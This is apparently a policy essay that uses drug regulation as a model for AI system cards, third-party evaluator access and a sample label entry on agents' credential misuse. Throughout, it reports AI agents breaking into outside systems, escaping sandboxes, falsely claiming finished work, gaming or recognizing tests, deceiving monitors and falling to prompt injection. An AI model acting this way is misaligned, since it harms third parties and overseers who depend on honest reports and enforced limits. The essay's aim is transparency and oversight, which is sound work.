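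This works for drugs because the same molecule at the same concentration should have the same effects, including effects nobody measured. No single measurement can show that two models will behave the same way in everything else. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for instance, false claims of finished work stayed about as common, while replies encouraging emotional dependence more than doubled. A new version could pass on the first behavior and fail badly on the second, so equivalence would have to be shown one behavior at a time.

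Combinations of drugs are a better comparison for a model with a customer's system prompt, tools and fine-tuning. A person who takes 10 medicines is taking 45 different pairs, and no company has tested them all. But pharmacologists can predict many of the harmful pairs. A drug that blocks a liver enzyme tends to raise the level of every other drug that the enzyme breaks down, so a label can warn about the whole group.

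Nobody has a comparable theory of system prompts. In peralice's small experiment, a line revealing the test sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by the version before it. If the same sentence can affect two successive models so differently, a developer can do little to predict the effects of thousands of customers' prompts.

Unlike patients, however, customers can test their own combinations. A hospital could run its modified model through 1,000 simulated cases before using it with patients. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that companies deploying someone else's model have the expertise, money or inside information to test it as well as the developer could. A developer could help by supplying its tests along with the model.

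Drug law also suggests who should be responsible for disclosure. A company that puts two approved drugs into one pill generally needs approval for the combination, even if doctors have prescribed both drugs for decades. By the same logic, a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result should publish its own rates. That seems fair for a software vendor, but it would be excessive for a shop owner who adds a paragraph of instructions to a model.

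### Nobody between the model and the user

Prescription labels are written for doctors, who know the patient and can turn a long list of risks into advice. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation relies on doctors, and on the threat of lawsuits, to control what happens to a drug after approval. Most people who use a chatbot have no such adviser.

But people also buy painkillers and allergy pills without seeing a doctor. The FDA allows this only for drugs that consumers can use safely by following the label. It often asks the company to test whether ordinary people understand the label and can tell whether the drug is right for them. Drugs too dangerous or complicated for that require a prescription.

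For AI, this approach would put limits on the product before relying on the label. A chatbot for the general public would have to be safe enough for someone who never reads its system card. Agents with access to passwords or payments could go only to organizations that have someone qualified to read the card and set the permissions. In a large company, a security or purchasing team could act roughly as the prescriber. A person who installs a powerful agent on a home computer would have no one to do this.

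#### Harm to people who never saw a warning

A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears the risk and gets the benefit, but an AI agent can harm people who get neither a benefit nor a warning. Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, and a better system card wouldn't have protected it.

Drugs can also hurt people who don't take them. Testosterone gel has a boxed warning because some children showed signs of early puberty after touching the skin of men who used it. The label instructs the men to wash their hands and cover the skin where they applied the gel. The child's protection depends on the user, who can easily follow these instructions and probably cares about the child.

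A system card could likewise tell a company not to give an agent internet access without a monitor. The company may have less reason to comply than a father does, because the people at risk are strangers. In the Hugging Face case, the developer was running its own model. Making the developer pay for the damage in such cases, as the SAFE AI Act would, gives it a better reason to be careful than a stern warning would.

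### People who provoke the behavior

Few patients try to bring on a side effect, but some users work hard to make a model misbehave, so a model's rate of bad behavior depends on how hard users try and how many attempts they make.

Opioid painkillers raise a similar problem. Some people crush the pills to snort or inject them, so companies have designed pills that are harder to crush. In its guidance, the FDA advises these companies to have laboratories try to defeat the protection, and to measure how much experienced drug users like the tampered product. The label can then describe the results separately from the side effects of normal use. A system card could likewise report how often a behavior occurs with ordinary users, and separately report how many attempts or hours determined attackers needed to produce it.

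Publishing these results could do harm. If a card reveals that an agent is more likely to bypass its monitor when told that a deadline is near, a careful customer will avoid mentioning deadlines, but an attacker will invent one to make a bypass more likely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial secrecy as two reasons the company can't publish everything about its safety work.

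The card could also enter the training data of later models, which might learn to recognize the tests it describes or possibly to imitate the behavior. Drug labels have a somewhat similar effect, since patients who read that a pill causes nausea are more likely to report it. But a drug company can measure that effect with a placebo group that gets the same warning. AI developers already have trouble interpreting good results. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the companies' alignment tests.

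A developer can reduce both risks by publishing the rate and the general conditions while keeping the exact prompts private. A figure such as "3.1% of scenarios" seems unlikely to help an attacker much. The developer can also mark its test files so that other developers can filter them out of their training data, although news stories and forum posts will repeat the findings without the mark. The more serious problem is that readers can't check a rate without seeing the test behind it, so an independent party has to check it for them.

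### Developers that test their own models

Drug companies also run their own trials, but their results are more credible because the FDA sees the trials' design and data. The FDA follows the results on roughly the same schedule as the company and requires a huge file of evidence before the company can sell the drug. An AI developer's tests and system card get no such review.

The best available reply to the objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies in late 2026. But the evaluators see and publish less than one might expect from the announcements.

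#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The team's six members get company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the design of its models. It encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

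METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still demand that METR remove certain categories of information, such as text that would reproduce Anthropic's confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what belongs in each category. METR can tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information and weaker publication rights, and those at the lowest of its three levels need the company's approval to publish.

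On October 20, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low as of July 15. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

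METR read the private version of the report, which included examples of worrying behavior and how the monitors responded to it. METR concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested, and it recommended publishing four of the items Anthropic had removed from the public version. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the evidence behind a system card.

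The next round was less transparent. METR spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

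Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

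Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If a drug label said that a side effect affected "less than 2%" of patients when the company's uncertain estimate was 1.97%, the statement might be true, but an FDA reviewer would probably ask for the number.

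#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work, though he welcomes all four choices.

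Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, and the table sets them beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
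| What the company can have removed | Information in set categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic decides what falls into a category | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
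| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | The access it really had | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

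The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same tendency in another internal-only model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale Collective, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

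Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use the next day, but less sense for a tendency to lie about finished work, because customers could start checking the model's work as soon as they knew. Drug companies must meet their 15-day reporting deadline whether or not they have found a remedy.

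#### How close this comes to the FDA

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 of them in US government agencies as of May 2022, though those examiners cover thousands of banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

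The concern about ties is reasonable, but METR disclosed them itself, and its October review was fairly harsh even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. Industry money doesn't necessarily disqualify an evaluator either. Drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's drug work, but a company can't cut the fees when it dislikes a decision. Anthropic says it would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay evaluators in the long run. Neither arrangement exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly.

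The objection about loss of access is harder to answer. An evaluator that criticizes a company too much may not be invited back, and it can't make the company change a misleading sentence, though it can say publicly that the sentence is misleading. METR also reviews the redactions. For an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged them by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. This gives readers some idea of what they are missing, but the FDA would get the data itself.

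### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, is one of two early studies that asked whether AI should go through something like the FDA's full approval process. It drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, and compared them mainly with medical devices. It says a regulator should consider the model and its data, as well as where people will use the model, how competent they are and whether they can choose not to deal with it. It also notes that the FDA approves the protocol a company will use for its tests.

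Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful the following year. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A company will test more thoroughly if the regulator is harder to convince than the company's own managers, and it has a reason to behave well because it will soon need approval for another product.

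Drug labeling depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Toxicologists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability and consequences. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could list all the main harms from AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. They compared AI red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices because nobody had imagined one.

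Another objection is that a regulator might never see some models. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. A developer might also train a model without telling the regulator. The largest training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could probably notice them, but smaller developers would be harder to track.

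Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval impossible, and suggest that governments experiment and learn. The FDA isn't a perfect model either. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA does more than keep bad products off the market, and that its most useful lesson for AI is how to produce information. By demanding evidence, the agency helped create a field of experts in drug testing. On this view, a regulator could be worth having even if it rarely refused a model, as long as it made developers run and share tests they would otherwise skip.

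OpenAI's forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior suggest that developers can now measure common faults well enough to give rates for them. Carpenter and Ezell's doubt still holds for the gravest risks. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly check. Her second complaint is partly an argument for labels, because an auditor could rerun the tasks to check a claim such as "In 10,000 coding tasks with permission to edit files, the model tampered with the tests 40 times."

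The 2026 incidents also made approval at release look too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. But drug law also has an earlier checkpoint. A company must notify the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. A similar check could come before a developer gives an unreleased model internet access.

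Slow review would be a problem at either checkpoint. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about 10 months. If an AI regulator took as long, then at the pace of OpenAI's GPT-5 releases, four newer models would be waiting by the time it approved the first. It would be much faster to let each new version keep its predecessor's label if it passed a set of equivalence tests, but the tests would have to cover the right behaviors.

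## A worked label entry for one model propensity

European and Californian rules already require AI developers to document some of what a side-effect label would contain, and system cards supply more. But both lack a short entry that combines a behavior's definition, rate, comparison, incidents and precautions. The sample entry below is an attempt at one for a single behavior, an AI agent using credentials (passwords, keys or login tokens) that nobody gave it.

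### What the existing documents contain

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. It lists ten propensities as possible sources of that harm:

1. acting against what people intend
2. acting against human values, for example by disregarding fundamental rights
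3. using its abilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. making things up, spreading misinformation or obscuring sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness
8. seeking power, or harmfully resisting changes to its goals
9. colluding with other AI systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

Using someone else's password fits best under lawlessness, which covers disregard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The Code sets no specific test or maximum acceptable rate for any of its ten propensities. Developers must define their risk tiers by capability and may add propensities to those definitions.

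A developer must normally give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model's propensities and expected uses, and gives every test result that matters for large-scale risks, along with how the developer scored the tests and how the results compare across versions. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which helps prevent a developer from showing only its best examples. The office can ask for more samples. The Code mentions large samples and statistical significance as ways to show that a test is sound, but it doesn't require a confidence interval.

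The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the office does not approve the wording. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce large-scale risks. A developer could therefore report a model's rate of credential misuse to the regulator without disclosing it to customers.

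California's SB 53 requires less documentation but makes more of it public. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the law's approach as "very light-touch". When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, any general restrictions, and basic facts such as the release date. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can include all this in a system card. The required report has no section for propensities, so a developer could comply without disclosing that its model often misused customers' passwords, unless its assessment had treated the behavior as a catastrophic risk.

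System cards disclose more. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to about 210 pages, nearly 50 of them on alignment. Some of its results could go on a label almost unchanged. In one set of prompt-injection tests, for example, 2 of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and these came from 2 of the 14 scenarios. For the behavior in the specimen, the card's list of key findings compares models without giving numbers. It reports that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5.

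OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) has a dated changelog that records a correction to health-test results and updates to some alignment tests. In the safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including unauthorized transactions and excessive access. Credential misuse is presumably among these actions, but a customer who mainly worries about passwords needs a separate figure for it.

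The table compares these documents with a drug label.

| Part of a drug label | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report | Anthropic and OpenAI system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Expected uses, without approval | Intended uses, without approval | No approved uses |
| Boxed warning | None | None | A summary at the front, with contents the developer chooses |
| Contraindications and precautions | The developer's own safeguards and their limits | General restrictions on use | No required section |
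| Side-effect rates with a comparison | Test results relevant to large-scale risks | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Many rates, usually compared with earlier models |
| Reports after release | Separate incident reports to the authorities | Separate, confidential incident reports | Mostly in separate posts |
| Dated revisions | Yes, with a changelog | A new report for a substantially modified model | Yes, in changelogs |
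| Regulator approves the wording | No | No | No |

### The specimen entry

This sample entry is for Claude Mythos 5.2. The test rates are system card figures reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Each "[blank]" marks information the developer would have to supply.

**ILLUSTRATION ONLY. Neither Anthropic nor any regulator wrote or approved this entry.**

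| Field | Use of credentials the agent was not given |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent uses a password, key or token that neither the user nor the task's instructions authorized it to use. |
| Conditions tested | A deliberately weakened sandbox. Tools, permissions, length of tasks and active safeguards: [blank]. The model may recognize tests, which could change the rate. |
| Rate in tests | 3.1% of scenarios, counting outside credentials and outside files together. Credentials alone: [blank]. Number of scenarios: [blank]. 95% confidence interval: [blank]. |
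| Comparison | Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%. Claude Mythos 5: 39%. Claude Mythos 5.1: [blank]. Mythos 5.2 in the same scenarios with the needed credential supplied: [blank]. |
| Rate in use | Not known. |
| Reported incidents | Mythos 5.2: [blank]. Earlier Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, and exceeded the permitted scope of a separate UK government test. These reports cover a wider behavior and don't give a rate. |
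| Severity | Ranges from opening one extra account to entering another organization's systems. Share of test cases at each level: [blank]. |
| Precautions | Keep unrelated credentials out of the agent's reach. Use credentials that expire and open only what the task needs. Require a person's approval for new access. Effect of these steps on the rate: [blank]. |
| Revise when | The model, its safeguards or its usual tools change materially; a serious incident or near miss occurs; or a new measurement falls outside the published interval. |
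| Version and date | Claude Mythos 5.2, released November 9, 2026. Version tested: [blank]. Entry dated December 5, 2026. |

### Where the fields come from and what they would cost

#### Definition and conditions

The definition serves the same purpose as a standard medical term in drug reporting. Anthropic's published rate combines cases involving credentials with cases involving files, although reading a stray file is usually much less serious than logging in with someone else's password. Separating them should take little work, because a rate of 3.1% in 1,000 scenarios leaves only 31 cases to sort.

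Deciding what counts as "given" is harder. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website, and the agent finds the database password in the project folder. Many users would want the agent to use it, but others would strongly object. The Model Report has to include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, which could settle such cases. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking the developer's advertisements and tests for intended behaviors that the specification leaves out. If a developer advertises an agent that finds its own way to log in to every account, it would need to explain why it also lists that behavior as a fault.

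The conditions field corresponds to the part of a drug label that describes the trials, including the dose and the kind of patient. The developer already knows its test conditions, so disclosing them is easy, though it risks helping attackers. Repeating the test in an ordinary sandbox with the usual safeguards on would take more work, but customers need the rate from that test more than the rate from the weakened sandbox.

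The warning about recognizing tests is the equivalent of the FDA's standard caveat on trial rates. In a stronger statement about GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, Apollo Research said that because Astra recognized tests more often, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" of whether the model was aligned. A label should include a sentence like that beside the rate.

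#### Rate and comparison

Drug trials report the number of patients as well as the percentage who had a reaction. The number matters here because 2 cases in 64 scenarios and 31 cases in 1,000 both give a rate of about 3.1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.9% to 10.7% for the first and 2.2% to 4.4% for the second. If Anthropic has the counts, it could easily add them.

Narrowing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take about 4,600 independent scenarios. Anthropic charges customers $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written for Mythos 5.2. If the agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 in each scenario, each run would cost $12 and the whole test about $55,000. Running two comparison models at the same price would bring the total to about $165,000.

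Anthropic already tests models at this scale. For Mythos 5.1, it generated tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Writing thousands of meaningfully different scenarios would probably cost more than running them.

The comparison field serves the same purpose as a placebo column. The most useful blank to fill is the last one, the rate in a harmless version of the test where the agent already has the credential it needs. This control would require a second set of runs and some careful editing of the scenarios.

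#### Rate in use and incidents

The term "Not known" comes from European drug labels. The nearest published figure is an overreach rate of under 0.01% of monitored outputs, from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1. That figure doesn't belong in the entry because it describes another model and a different group of behaviors.

The units also differ. If a task took 300 outputs and each had an independent 0.01% chance of overreach, nearly 3% of tasks would include overreach, which is close to the sandbox rate.

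Measuring the rate in use would be expensive, but developers have done similar work. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorized access, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Assuming 10,000 tokens per transcript, reading those at Mythos 5.2's customer price would cost about $740,000, compared with $38 million for the full set. A cheaper model could do much of this reading. To get a rate, Anthropic would also need people to check a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan did not pick out, since it may have missed some cases.

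The incidents field comes from the postmarketing part of a drug label. It should explain how the developer looked for incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents that the company found in a review prompted by OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement. That review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. An honest entry written in July would therefore have omitted the fourth incident.

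Keeping this field current would take some staff time and probably a good deal of lawyers' time. The EU Code should reduce the lawyers' time a little because under it, as under the drug rule, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

#### Severity and precautions

Drug regulators judge the seriousness of a side effect by what happened to the patient. For an agent, the equivalent is whose systems it entered and what it did there. Anthropic gave a low severity rating to a case in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files. In a high-severity case, described in OpenAI's timeline of its incident, agents exploited a flaw in how login tokens were renewed to become administrators of an internal software server. Grading the flagged cases would take a few days of expert time, and a customer would learn much more from the grades than from the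 average rate.

The precautions come from the warnings section, where the FDA wants specific steps instead of advice to be careful. The three in the specimen are ordinary security practice, and OpenAI took similar steps when it rebuilt its server, revoking the agents' credentials and tightening access. But a precaution can sound sensible and still not work. In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, extra detectors cut the success rate of prompt-injection attacks on Fable 5.1 from about 57% of attempts to 13%. A developer could test each credential precaution the same way, with roughly the same effort as the original test.

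#### Revision, version and date

The EU Code's rule for revising Model Reports resembles the rule for drug labels. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's propensities have changed, the model has new tools, or there has been a near miss. For its most capable models, the developer must also normally send an update every six months. It can skip this update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. This condition is a looser version of the equivalence test for generic drugs.

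The last trigger in the specimen, a new measurement outside the published interval, is stricter than anything in the Code. It would also cause some needless revisions, because repeating the same test can give a result outside the interval by chance. A developer could reasonably rerun the test before changing the entry.

Updates also need to be easy to notice. Two days after release, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 had a changelog that listed a corrected test setting alongside a switch to American spelling. US drug labels list recent major changes on the first page, and a system card could easily do the same.

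The version field is hard to fill in because test results from an early version may not apply to the model that customers get. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.2's research abilities on observations from September 23, nearly seven weeks before release, and calls the version it tested an early one.

When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a possible cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the prompt-injection test with the 57% success rate, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on that model. A label entry that gives a rate for Fable 5.1 would also have to include which model answered and how often, information the developer's logs already contain.

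### What belongs in a box and what to leave out

Credential misuse would merit a boxed warning on an agent that can reach the internet or other people's accounts, because it meets the FDA's test of a serious reaction that careful use can prevent. Mythos 5.2 might also qualify because Anthropic gives access only to organizations it has vetted, and the FDA ordinarily puts a box on drugs with restricted distribution. A chatbot with no tools wouldn't need a box for the same behavior, since it can't use a password to log in to anything.

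Buyers currently have to look for this finding. The Mythos 5.2 card covers sandbox escapes in section 6.5.1, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A box on the first page could state the main point in two sentences: "In tests, this model has used credentials or files from outside its permitted environment. Keep unrelated credentials out of its reach."

Two other behaviors seem serious enough for a boxed warning. One is disabling or deceiving a monitor, because many of a customer's other precautions depend on the monitor. The other is encouraging suicide or reinforcing delusions, on products open to the public. The FDA doesn't require a confirmed case before a drug gets a boxed warning, so a developer could add either behavior based on good test evidence. Help with biological weapons is at least as serious, but a boxed warning would do little to prevent it. Malicious users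 would ignore the warning and honest customers can do little about the risk, so the developer's safeguards have to address it.

Making things up and falsely claiming to have finished work belong in the ordinary list, with rates. Every current model probably does both to some extent, so a boxed warning about them would appear on every product and people would soon stop reading it.

Much of a system card should stay out of the label. The Mythos 5.1 card has 27 pages on the model's apparent welfare, which may matter for other reasons but don't help a hospital set an agent's permissions. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Companies that use the model as a grader need to know that, but hardly anyone else does. "Unreliable performance", from the EU list, is too vague to be an entry unless the developer breaks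 it into specific faults.

To avoid clutter, drug labels can leave out reactions that were at least as common with the placebo. This rule would backfire for AI models if a developer used an older model as the placebo. Credential misuse, at 3.1% in the new model and 3.3% in the older one, would be left off the label. The rule should apply only when the comparison is with a harmless version of the test, and serious behaviors should stay on the label whatever the older model did.
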